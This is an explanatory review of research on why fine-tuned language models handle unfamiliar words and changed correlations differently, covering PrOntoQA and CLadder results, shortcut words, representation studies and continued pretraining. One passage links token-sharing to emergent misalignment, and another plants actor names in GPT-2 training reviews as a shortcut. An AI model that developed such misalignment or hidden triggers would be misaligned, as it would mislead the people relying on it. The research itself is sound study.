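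The causal questions come from CLadder. Each one has a description of a small causal system, some probabilities and a yes-or-no question. In one example, an alarm rings 51% of the time if a husband sets it and 42% if he doesn't, and the question is whether setting it makes ringing more likely. Other questions are about what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened if something had been different.

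Gui and Ji used three test sets for each task:

- The commonsense set has familiar words and familiar facts, like the examples above.
- The anti-commonsense set has familiar words, but with the events swapped or altered. Such a question might state that every tabby is a snake, or ask whether eating citrus makes an alarm ring.
- The nonsense set replaces the names of events and categories with random strings such as "xvua".

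They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on commonsense questions only. The table gives its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on 90% of the data, with the change from the commonsense score in brackets. One version learned to give only the answer, and the other to write out its reasoning first. (The paper's main subject is a different training method, CAPT, which replaces event names with random letters.)

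| Task and output | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, answer only | 100% | 58% (−42) | 77.25% (−22.75) |
| PrOntoQA, with reasoning | 100% | 74% (−26) | 83.75% (−16.25) |
| CLadder, answer only | 90.29% | 86.54% (−3.75) | 80.08% (−10.21) |
| CLadder, with reasoning | 95.38% | 95.67% (+0.29) | 88.09% (−7.29) |

On PrOntoQA, swapping the facts lowered the answer-only model's score by almost twice as many points as replacing the names did. On CLadder, replacing the names lowered its score by almost three times as many points as swapping the events did. Writing out the reasoning reduced all four losses, one of them to zero, but the same change still caused the larger loss on each task. This was also true when Gui and Ji fine-tuned on only 100 or 200 examples.

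The reversal matters because no fixed ranking of difficulty fits both tasks. If nonsense names did more harm on both, they might simply make any question harder. The gaps between the two altered sets, 19.25 points on PrOntoQA and 6.46 on CLadder, are also probably too large to be due to the choice of test questions. The scores are consistent with test sets of 400 questions for PrOntoQA and a little over 1,000 for CLadder, which would give 95% margins of error of about 6 and 3 points for these gaps. But the paper gives only one score per condition, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

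### Recalled facts

A perfect score on commonsense PrOntoQA is weak evidence that a model reasons from the stated facts, because the right answer always agrees with the real world. The model can instead recall that cats are furry, either from pretraining or from the fine-tuning examples. The original program takes its true facts from only three hand-written sets, and the worked examples in Gui and Ji's paper, about numbers, cats and butterflies, appear to come from the same three.

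Whether a claim is true in the real world thus perfectly predicts the label during fine-tuning, but not in the anti-commonsense set. If the swaps are random, a model that only recalls facts should be right about half the time on this set. The answer-only model scores 58%, which is not far above that.

The model's score of 77.25% on the nonsense questions shows that it could do more than recall. If it either worked out the answer correctly or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, it must have worked out 54.5% of these questions. By the same calculation, it worked out only 16% of the anti-commonsense questions, although both sets require the same kind of deduction. Familiar words apparently made the model worse at using the stated facts.

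More fine-tuning data didn't help the answer-only model on the anti-commonsense PrOntoQA questions. It scored 61.5% after 100 examples, 62.5% after 200 and 58% after fine-tuning on 90% of the data. On the anti-commonsense CLadder questions, the same increases in data raised its score from 60.1% to 68.85% and then to 86.54%. CLadder's answers usually depend on the probabilities given in the question, which aren't part of general knowledge.

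### Associations from pretraining

Some of these losses may have existed before fine-tuning. Gui and Ji don't give scores for the original Qwen model, but they tested three OpenAI models that they had not fine-tuned on either task.

| Model | PrOntoQA: commonsense, anti-commonsense, nonsense | CLadder: commonsense, anti-commonsense, nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.25%, 54.5%, 44.05% | 50.96%, 48.65%, 49.12% |
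| GPT-4o-mini | 83.5%, 61.25%, 78% | 56.44%, 59.13%, 56.45% |
| GPT-4o | 85%, 67%, 78.25% | 55.58%, 55.67%, 55.76% |
| GPT-4o with reasoning | 86.5%, 80.25%, 80.5% | 70%, 71.15%, 72.36% |

On PrOntoQA, GPT-4o already lost 18 points when the facts contradicted common sense and about 7 with nonsense names. So the anti-commonsense set tests associations from pretraining as well as any that fine-tuning added. The fine-tuned Qwen model lost more than twice as much, but it is much smaller, so we can't attribute the difference to fine-tuning alone.

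CLadder looks different, because nonsense names did not hurt GPT-4o's performance, even when it wrote out its reasoning and scored well above chance. The ten-point loss in the fine-tuned model may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which taught it to solve causal problems about a limited set of events. Something similar happened on Corr2Cause, where fine-tuned models failed on problems with renamed variables. Running the same three tests on Qwen2.5-3B before fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning caused the loss.

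In an older experiment that went in the opposite direction, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, fine-tuned models on syllogisms (two-premise arguments) written with only invented words. Each question offered nine possible conclusions, including "Nothing follows". They then tested the models on syllogisms with real words, 640 that agreed with common sense and 270 whose correct conclusions contradicted it. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B had a perfect or near-perfect score, and common sense no longer biased its answers.

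None of the category names in the test appeared in that model's fine-tuning data, and many conclusions contradicted what it had learned in pretraining. Neither change hurt its performance much. Pretrained associations alone are therefore not enough to cause a loss like the one on PrOntoQA. It probably also matters that Gui and Ji's fine-tuning examples rewarded the model for following those associations, though the two experiments used different models and kinds of question.

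### The missing test set

Nonsense names remove both familiar words and their associations, so a full two-by-two test would also need a set with new words but unchanged associations. For PrOntoQA, this set could state the same true facts with "moggy" instead of "cat" and "hairy" instead of "furry", as long as the replacement words never appear in the fine-tuning data.

If the answer-only model scored 100% on such a set, new words alone would do no harm, and the 22.75-point loss on nonsense would come from the missing associations. A score near 77% would mean that the new words caused the whole loss. On CLadder, a score of about 90% would mean that new words alone do no harm, while a score of about 80% would confirm that the model is mainly sensitive to vocabulary shift on that task, which the existing scores only suggest.

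The missing set would also determine the interaction. Let *M* be its score, and let the nonsense set stand in for the combination of new words and changed associations. Then

PrOntoQA: 77.25 − *M* − 58 + 100 = 119.25 − *M*

CLadder: 80.08 − *M* − 86.54 + 90.29 = 83.83 − *M*.

Since *M* can't exceed 100, the interaction on PrOntoQA is at least +19.25 points. Changing both the words and their associations did less harm than the separate effects would predict, as with the imaginary classifier that had memorised topic words. On CLadder, the interaction would be −6.46 points if new words caused no loss and +3.75 if they caused all of the loss on nonsense strings. These figures are rough because nonsense strings have no associations, whereas a proper fourth set would use new words with swapped associations.

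Random strings may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to either shift. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares models that learn facts by fine-tuning with models that get the same facts in the prompt. Putting the facts in the prompt helped less when the names were nonsense, and the paper suggests that such words may interfere with reasoning over long texts. A CLadder question repeats each event name several times, so strings that take more tokens could make the question noticeably longer, which might explain some of the ten-point loss.

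### Does the order depend on the model?

Saparov and He had earlier used PrOntoQA to test InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with true facts, false facts and invented category names. The model did much better with true facts, partly because it could skip steps whose results it had already learned. Its accuracy was only slightly lower with false facts than with invented names.

Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, had more trouble with invented names than with false facts. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) reports that the model's accuracy on a modified version of PrOntoQA was 35.9% with invented names and 52.5% with false facts. An answer counted as correct only if every step matched the expected one, which may have been harder with names like "sterpus" and "yumpus". In Gui and Ji's tests, GPT-3.5 also lost more points with nonsense names (12.2) than with swapped facts (1.75).

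These models learned the task from examples in the prompt or received no training on it, so their results don't contradict those for the fine-tuned Qwen model. But they do rule out a general claim that models are sensitive to associations on logic questions and to words on causal questions. Perhaps a weaker model struggles to follow an argument about unfamiliar names, while a stronger one can follow it but is still swayed by familiar facts.

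### Syllogisms in twelve languages

A 2026 competition in SemEval, a series of shared tasks for language researchers, came close to crossing both factors. It asked teams to judge the validity of syllogisms in 12 languages and measured how much the plausibility of the conclusion affected each model's judgments. Each syllogism was either valid or invalid, with a plausible or implausible conclusion. For example, "All birds can swim, eagles are birds, so eagles can swim" is valid but has an implausible conclusion.

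Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a fairly small multilingual model. The four combinations of validity and plausibility were about equally common in the training data, so plausibility was little help in predicting validity. On the English test, the model reached 100% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, and plausibility had no effect. On the multilingual test, accuracy was 91.15% and the content effect, a measure of how much accuracy varies across the four combinations, was 8.29%.

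A harder version of the task, with irrelevant premises added, allows a better comparison because the team tested the same arguments in their original languages and in an English translation by ChatGPT. Of the two models in the table, the first was trained with a penalty for relying on plausibility. The second was also trained to give matching answers to simple and complex wordings of an argument, among other additions.

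| Training | Original languages: accuracy, content effect | English translation: accuracy, content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 84.37%, 8.24% | 89.06%, 2.21% |
| Penalty and matching answers | 88.02%, 4.99% | 89.06%, 5.03% |

Plausibility and wording thus interact in the first model and hardly at all in the second. But the scores suggest a test of only 192 arguments, so the difference between 84.37% and 89.06% would be just nine arguments. The translation may also have made some arguments clearer. More importantly, the models were trained on all 12 languages, so the test doesn't show what happens when the words are new to the fine-tuned model.

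In *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts*, Waldis and Gurevych (2023) fine-tuned several models on eleven tasks, each time leaving one topic, language or source of text out of the fine-tuning data. The table gives F1 scores for DeBERTa-v3 (the multilingual version where the language changes), first when the training and test texts come from the same mix and then when the test texts come from the held-out topic, language or source.

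| Task | What is new in the test | Same mix | Held-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | Language | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Stance on political questions | Language | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Sentiment of reviews | Product group | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Dataset | 95.4 | 55.6 |
| Stance on various claims | Dataset | 63.3 | 29.6 |

A new language replaces nearly all the words, yet it cost at most 2.4 points. The multilingual model had learned all the languages in pretraining, so these words were new only to the task. A new dataset, although still in English, cost 34 to 40 points. One of the three datasets for judging whether a sentence follows from another is HANS, in which the usual link between shared words and the label fails. In the stance datasets, the proportions of the labels also differed more than in any other task, so label shift probably caused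 part of that loss. (The paper calls differences in what texts are about "semantic", which is not the meaning of semantic shift here.)

### Does one score predict another?

Developers rarely have separate tests for the two shifts. More often, they take a second dataset for the same task and treat the score as a measure of general robustness. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether this works for question answering, where a model must find the answer in a passage.

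They took five popular models fine-tuned only on SQuAD and trained several more themselves. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets and by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and calculated how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

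The second column of the table shows how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its average drop in accuracy on questions that the shortcuts don't solve.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking | Drop after training on this dataset |
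|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, which doesn't change the order.)

Two of the five new datasets predicted reliance on shortcuts much less accurately than SQuAD's ordinary test did. Even NewsQA, which agreed well overall, was misleading about the top-ranked models. A developer who picked the best model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could get one that relied 23% more on shortcuts than the most robust model.

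One possible reason is that the other datasets seem to reward the same shortcuts as SQuAD. The last column shows that models trained on them relied on the same shortcuts as models trained on SQuAD, and about five times as much in the case of TriviaQA and SearchQA. Moving to one of these datasets changes the passages and the wording, but a model that relies on the shortcuts can still score well, so the change is closer to a vocabulary shift than to a semantic one. This can't be the whole explanation, since TriviaQA rewarded shortcuts strongly and still gave the best ranking. The researchers suspect that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also affected the scores.

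### Correlations within a single training run

Good models tend to do well on every test, which can make the tests seem to agree more than they do. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed this effect. They fine-tuned eight models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on 128 sentence pairs from either MultiNLI or SNLI, and tested them on seven other collections at many points during training. For each collection *d* and each saved copy *t* of the model, they computed

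e(*d*, *t*) = accuracy on *d* − the accuracy expected from the in-distribution score.

The expected accuracy came from a smooth curve fitted to the saved copies. A positive value means the model did better on the new collection than expected from its ordinary test score. They then correlated these values between pairs of collections. Sun and colleagues' comparison of 18 data splits had no such control.

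One pair of test sets comes fairly close to comparing the two shifts. SNLI and MultiNLI differ in topic and style but probably share many of their crowd workers' shortcuts, while the shortcut based on shared words fails on HANS. The table gives the correlation between results on HANS and on the other crowd-written collection.

| Model | Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | Fine-tuned on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | −0.35 | 0.09 |
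| OPT 6.7B | −0.63 | 0.27 |
| OPT 13B | −0.38 | −0.11 |
| OPT 30B | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.55 | −0.54 |

After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, all four OPT models (2022) tended to do worse than expected on HANS when they did better than expected on SNLI. The newer models showed the opposite pattern. When SNLI replaced MultiNLI as the training data, SmolLM's correlation changed from 0.55 to −0.54. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the other pairs, and the correlations didn't grow steadily with model size.

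Some of this variation may be noise. The OPT models fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored only 52% to 59% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, so there was little above-chance accuracy to correlate with anything. With just 128 examples, the models also had less chance to learn or unlearn a shortcut than in ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracies are easier to interpret than the correlations. After fine-tuning on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

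## Why can a model cope with one shift and fail under the other?

A likely explanation is that a fine-tuned model can apply a rule to an unfamiliar word if its internal representation of that word resembles that of a familiar one. Pretraining gives words with similar meanings similar representations, so learning that "delicious" goes with praise also changes how the model classifies "scrumptious". But fine-tuning strengthens every feature that helps predict the label, including a topic that just happens to correlate with it, so the model makes mistakes when that correlation changes. Experiments that intervene in models support both parts of this explanation, though mostly in small models.

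### How a rule spreads

Suppose a classifier turns each text into a list of numbers *x* and computes a score *w* · *x*, the sum of these numbers multiplied by learned weights. A positive score means praise. The classifier now trains on a text *a* whose label *y* is 1 for praise or −1 for a complaint. If *p* is the probability it gave to the right label and η is the learning rate, one step of standard training changes the score of any other text *b* by

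η (1 − *p*) *y* (x_a · x_b).

The last factor is large when the two texts have similar representations. Training on texts that contain "delicious" therefore also changes the model's output on similar texts that contain "scrumptious", even if that word never appears in the training data. The formula is exact only if the representations stay fixed, but ordinary fine-tuning changes them too.

The topic gains weight in the same way. Suppose each restaurant review is represented by two numbers, one for sentiment (1 for praise, −1 for complaints) and one for topic (1 for food, −1 for service). If food is the topic of 90% of the praise and 10% of the complaints, the first step over the whole dataset gives topic 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as much weight as sentiment. Suppose also that the model recognises new words of praise only half as clearly, giving them a sentiment number of 0.5. The table gives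 the score for praise, with the sentiment weight set to 1.

| Review | 90% fit the link, first step | 90% fit the link, long training | All fit the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old words, praises food | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| New words, praises food | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Old words, praises service | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| New words, praises service | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

New words alone never cause an error here, but after the first training step, praise of service gets the wrong label if its words are also new. Long training fixes this if the data contain exceptions to the link between praise and food, because only sentiment then classifies every review correctly. Similarly, Bandel and colleagues found that longer training reduced their models' reliance on word overlap. But if all the praise and none of the complaints are about food, the numbers for sentiment and food are equal in every training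 review. Each step then raises both weights by the same amount, so longer training can't separate them.

How prominent a feature was before fine-tuning also matters. If the representation expresses topic *k* times as strongly as sentiment, praise of service in old words scores 1 − 0.8*k*² after the first step. The score is negative once *k* exceeds about 1.12, so a prominent shortcut can outweigh a more accurate feature early in training.

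The opposite failure, in which new words do more harm, can arise because a word's representation also contains information about exactly which word it is. A rule that relies on this information won't carry over to a synonym, as may have happened on Corr2Cause. The weakness of this explanation is that it can account for either kind of failure, so it is easy to fit to a result afterwards unless someone measures which features the model relies on.

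### Sentences made from concepts

The theory in *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2022) shows how much a learner can gain from grouping words by concept. In a small version, three concepts (vegetables, dairy and meat) have four words each. Each sentence is generated from a sequence of concepts, such as dairy, dairy, vegetable, meat, vegetable, by replacing each concept with one of its words at random. The sequence also determines the sentence's label.

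Suppose the training data contain only one sentence from this sequence, "cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek", and the test sentence is "butter, yogurt, carrot, beef, lettuce". A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training sentence, could compare either words or concepts at each position. The second training sentence in the table has a different label.

| Training sentence | Matching words | Matching concepts |
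|---|---|---|
| cheese, butter, lettuce, chicken, leek | 0 | 5 |
| butter, potato, carrot, pork, cream | 2 | 3 |

Comparing words gives the wrong label, and comparing concepts gives the right one.

The full version has 150 words in five equal groups, nine-word sentences and 1,000 categories. Each category has a familiar concept sequence, with several training sentences, and an unfamiliar one with a single training sentence. The test uses new sentences from the unfamiliar sequences. Laurent and colleagues prove two results about nearest-neighbour classifiers:

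- If the representation replaces each word with its concept, the classifier makes no errors, provided that different categories have different sequences.
- If someone fixes the representation before knowing how the words are grouped, the classifier is wrong at least 98.4% of the time, averaged over all possible groupings and sequences. This holds for every possible fixed representation.

The second kind of learner improves only slowly with more examples. With *n* training sentences from each unfamiliar sequence, its success rate is at most 0.015*n* + 0.001, so five sentences allow at most 7.6%. A small neural network that learned its own representation was right 99.8% of the time with one sentence from each sequence.

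Matching words fails so badly because a test sentence often overlaps with the wrong training sentences. With 30 words per concept, the chance that it shares no word, position by position, with the one training sentence from its own sequence is (29/30)⁹, or about 74%. But in a training set of 6,000 sentences, about nine from other categories share at least two words with it by chance.

The network could learn the groups because each word appeared about 360 times in training. Those data would not show which group an unseen word belongs to, so its grouping has to come from pretraining, which the theory leaves out. The set-up also has no shortcut concepts, so it supports only the first half of the explanation.

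A follow-up, *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023), proves that words with the same role in a task end up with identical representations, given unlimited data and certain symmetries. This can fail when some words are rare. In an experiment with five training sentences per category and realistic word frequencies, a network gave common words larger representations than rare ones and reached only 45% accuracy. Normalising the size of each representation raised accuracy to 100%.

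But a word's role in a task can differ from its meaning. If every review that mentions "movie" is negative, "movie" predicts the label as well as "disappointing" does. The process that merges "butter" with "cheese" could then merge "movie" with "disappointing". *When Representations Align* (2024) presents another theory that predicts inputs with the same target merge, but it applies to networks whose initial weights are small. In the paper's experiments, networks with larger initial weights preserved a distinction that the task didn't need. A pretrained network starts from weights that already encode a great deal, so it is uncertain how fully its words would merge.

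### Paraphrases and lookalikes

Many studies have found that similar representations correlate with similar behaviour. For example, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites correlations of −0.46 and −0.61 between a word's surprisal under GPT-3 and its similarity to its context, but notes that there was no direct evidence that this similarity causes the predictions. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) reports that models which represent similar languages similarly do better on a multilingual benchmark, but this is also a correlation.

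Similar representations can also reflect shared words instead of shared meaning. To test this, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used triplets of sentences. In one, the anchor is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor changes only "inside" to "outside". At each layer of a model, they averaged the representations of a sentence's tokens or took that of the last token, and measured the distances between sentences. The success rate at layer ℓ is

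SR_ℓ = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[dist_ℓ(*a*, *p*) < min{dist_ℓ(*a*, *d*), dist_ℓ(*p*, *d*)}],

where *N* is the number of triplets, *a* is the anchor, *p* the paraphrase and *d* the distractor. The bracket counts 1 if the anchor and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor, and 0 otherwise. If the order of the three distances were random, the rate would be one third.

Overlapping words led to errors at every depth in tests of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, before and after instruction tuning, and of two embedding models, which are trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar representations. The errors were less frequent in the later layers, and instruction tuning helped mainly in the second half of the network.

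The embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place. They did much worse on sentence pairs that differed only in an attribute, such as open or closed boxes, or in a relation, such as inside or outside. They had evidently learned some distinctions far better than others from being trained for similarity of meaning.

Lookalikes caused the most trouble in the middle layers, even though a linear classifier had the most difficulty identifying the original tokens there. Tests of sentence meaning also often gave poor results in those layers, so a network doesn't simply start with words and gradually replace them with meanings. Rizwan and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements show what information one can recover from a layer, not which information causes the model's output.

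A low success rate also doesn't mean that a fine-tuned classifier would fail on the same sentences. The distance adds up all the differences between two representations, so many small differences in phrasing can outweigh one important difference in meaning. A classifier can learn to weight the important difference most heavily. The results therefore show that meaning doesn't dominate these representations, but not whether a classifier could use it.

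### Following the effect of one example

A more direct test is to change a model slightly and see which other texts the change affects. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, did this by fine-tuning a model on one example at a time. In one experiment with RoBERTa-large, they used 98 sentences containing words ending in "-er", some naming someone who does something, such as "teacher", and others making a comparison, such as "taller". They trained the model to prefer the word without its ending in one sentence, for example "tall" in place of "taller", and then measured how much more likely the same kind of replacement became in the other sentences.

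The table gives the average change in log-odds. A value of 1.73 means that the odds of the replacement rose about 5.6 times.

| Model | Same kind of word | Other kind of word |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.73 | 0.003 |
| Untrained, words share a token | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Untrained, words share no token | −0.12 | −0.08 |

In a network with random weights, what the network learned about one word carried over only to words that shared a token with it, regardless of their role. In the pretrained model, it carried over to words with the same role and hardly at all to words with different roles. The average effect between words with different roles was 0.04 even when they shared a token.

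When Rozner and Shain trained models to replace a noun with an invented word, the replacement spread more to uses of the noun in the same sense than to uses in other senses. This might help explain why a model can go wrong when reviewers start using "sick" as a compliment, since what it learned about the familiar sense may not carry over to the new one.

These experiments are good evidence for the first half of the explanation because the researchers chose the training example and measured its effect. But the researchers didn't separately change how close two words' representations were, so the results don't prove that closeness itself causes learning to transfer from one word to the other. The method was also less sensitive for words made of several tokens, and many unfamiliar words are made of several tokens.

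A model-editing experiment suggests that shared words still matter in newer methods. Rizwan and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights to replace a single fact, and then tested the model on other facts that should have stayed the same. The model's most likely next token changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edited one and 49.3% of prompts worded differently. Shared wording made the side effects more common, but most of them would probably have occurred without it.

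Both experiments are relevant to the piggyback hypothesis, a 2026 proposal that tokens shared between the fine-tuning data and other inputs carry learned behaviour from one domain to another. If the hypothesis is correct, it might help explain emergent misalignment. The RoBERTa results are evidence against a version in which any shared token is enough. They are weaker evidence against a version about chat markers or a fixed instruction, because these have much the same role in every conversation as well as the same tokens.

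Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave traces in a model's activations on unrelated text. In other experiments, researchers measured models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after such fine-tuning. When they added the difference to a model's activations, the model produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and general content. The trace can therefore affect the model's output, but this result doesn't show which tokens spread the behaviour in ordinary use.

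### What happens to shortcut words

The second half of the explanation predicts that fine-tuning will treat a shortcut much like real evidence for the label. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on these reviews and looked up the words with representations most similar to that of each shortcut word. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted", while "book" had moved close to "perfect" and "remarkable".

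To measure this movement, they took the word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and computed

(1/100) Σ |f*(neighbour *i* before) − f*(neighbour *i* after)|,

where f* is the probability of one of the two labels according to a model trained on unfiltered reviews. For "movie", the average change was 67.4 percentage points after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones.

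Chew and colleagues then limited how much fine-tuning could change the model. The table's third column gives accuracy on test reviews filtered in the same way, and its last column gives accuracy on unfiltered reviews that contain "book" or "movie".

| Training | Change for "movie" | Filtered reviews | Unfiltered reviews with a shortcut word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.4 | 95.7% | 53.3% |
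| Penalty for changing the representations | 2.28 | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalty for changing the weights | 4.83 | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Only the final classifier trained | 0 | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews | 0.09 | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Keeping the words closer to their original positions greatly reduced the failure. But both penalties also restrict what else the model can learn, so the improvement doesn't prove that the errors occurred because these particular words moved. Accuracy still fell by 12.2 points when training changed only the final classifier and left the representations fixed, so a model can evidently learn a shortcut from its pretrained representations.

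The researchers also kept the fine-tuned representations fixed and retrained only the final classifier on unfiltered reviews. Accuracy on the reviews with shortcut words rose from 53.3% to 88.9%. This suggests that the representations still contained most of the information needed to recognise sentiment, but the old classifier had given it too little weight.

The movement is also somewhat less surprising than it looks. Chew and colleagues fed each word to the model on its own and used the output of the last layer before the classifier. If the model predicts a complaint from "movie" alone, that output will resemble its output for "disappointing", so the neighbours may reflect the prediction more than they explain it.

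"Film" was one of the closest neighbours of "movie" before fine-tuning, but its score was only 0.03 after training on the filtered reviews. Those reviews still included positive ones that contained "film", so the model probably learned to treat the two words differently. What a model learns about one word can spread to similar words, but training examples that contain those words can limit or undo the effect.

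### Shortcuts that a few attention heads carry

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a shortcut through GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, so the names appeared in about 0.3% of the training data. Putting a name into reviews with the opposite sentiment then lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that paired a name with the opposite sentiment.

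To find the cause, they ran the model on a review with a shortcut name and again with a random name, and copied individual activations from one run to the other. This showed that the early layers retrieved information about the name. A few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in the last layers then used it to push the answer towards a label. Copying only the activations along this path reproduced 57% of the harm that the "negative" actor's name did to the model's answers on positive reviews.

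Switching off the heads that carried the shortcut reduced the average loss from 30 to 6 points, and accuracy on reviews with their original actors changed by less than one point. This is stronger evidence than the movement of "movie" because the researchers removed most of the failure by disabling a specific part of a trained model. It also shows that GPT-2 could still classify a review from its other words, but the name overrode them. It is unknown whether the same is true of broader shortcuts, such as a review's topic, because a topic can show up in many words across a text.

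### Old features in new uses

If fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses features it already has, the model could keep its pretrained knowledge of synonyms even as it learns a bad rule. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, looked for such reuse in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders on the base version, before instruction tuning, and then applied the base version's features to the chat version. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as the sum of a few features from a long list, here at most 100 out of 65,536.

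The features still worked well. Moving from ordinary text to conversations increased the share of variation they failed to explain by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. But the two models represented roughly one token in six or eight quite differently, and for those tokens only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts more than it creates new ones.

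However, the method is biased toward this conclusion because a list made from the base model can't contain features that appear only after fine-tuning. Any new feature would be part of the reconstruction error. On the tokens that the models represented differently, that error was 30% to 70% as large as the difference between the models, so new features could account for some of the difference.

Their intervention provides better evidence, though for only one behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, they found which of the base model's features were most active on harmful requests after instruction tuning. Adding or removing a combination of these features changed how often the chat model refused requests. A combination chosen by activity in the base model, before tuning, had a much weaker effect, and the two sets of 64 features shared only five. Existing features had taken on a new role in refusal, but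 this doesn't establish that a classifier learns shortcuts in the same way.

Fine-tuning may also suppress features. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that training on worked reasoning repurposes some features for the new task and suppresses others that only the base model uses, while performance on general tasks gets much worse. This suppression could explain why a model that could use a word before fine-tuning can't afterwards, but the paper's experiments weren't about vocabulary.

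Researchers tested how a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for security work classified PowerShell commands. It classified commands accurately in their usual form but could fail when the researchers replaced a command with an alias or rebuilt it from pieces of text, even though the code did the same thing. By intervening on the model, they traced the classification to attention in the later layers, along a pathway that already existed in Llama before fine-tuning. So a model can reuse an existing pathway and still depend on the exact words in its fine-tuning data.

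## Which changes to training help with which shift?

Extra pretraining and reworded examples can help with vocabulary shift because they teach a model more ways of saying the same thing, but they don't change the correlations in the fine-tuning data. Helping with semantic shift requires changing those correlations or what the model can learn from them. The CAPT method addresses both shifts by replacing names with random letters, but it works only if the answer doesn't depend on the names.

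### Continued pretraining on domain text

Before fine-tuning, a developer can continue a model's pretraining on unlabelled text from the new source. Given enough British reviews, for instance, a model could learn that "scrummy" appears in the same contexts as "delicious". What the model then learns about one word during fine-tuning should carry over to the other.

In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa on four kinds of text. To guess where it would help, they compared the 10,000 most common words in each domain with those in text like RoBERTa's original training data. News and reviews shared many of these words, while biomedical and computer science papers shared far fewer. The table gives F1 scores after fine-tuning on each task, averaged over five runs.

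| Task | No extra text | Text from the same domain | Text from an unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science papers | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Partisanship of news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| Topic of news | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
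| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

The scientific tasks tended to gain more, but the largest gain, 12.4 points, was on a test with only 139 examples. The other seven tasks gained 1.4 points on average. Training on text from an unrelated domain lowered the score on five of the eight tasks, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

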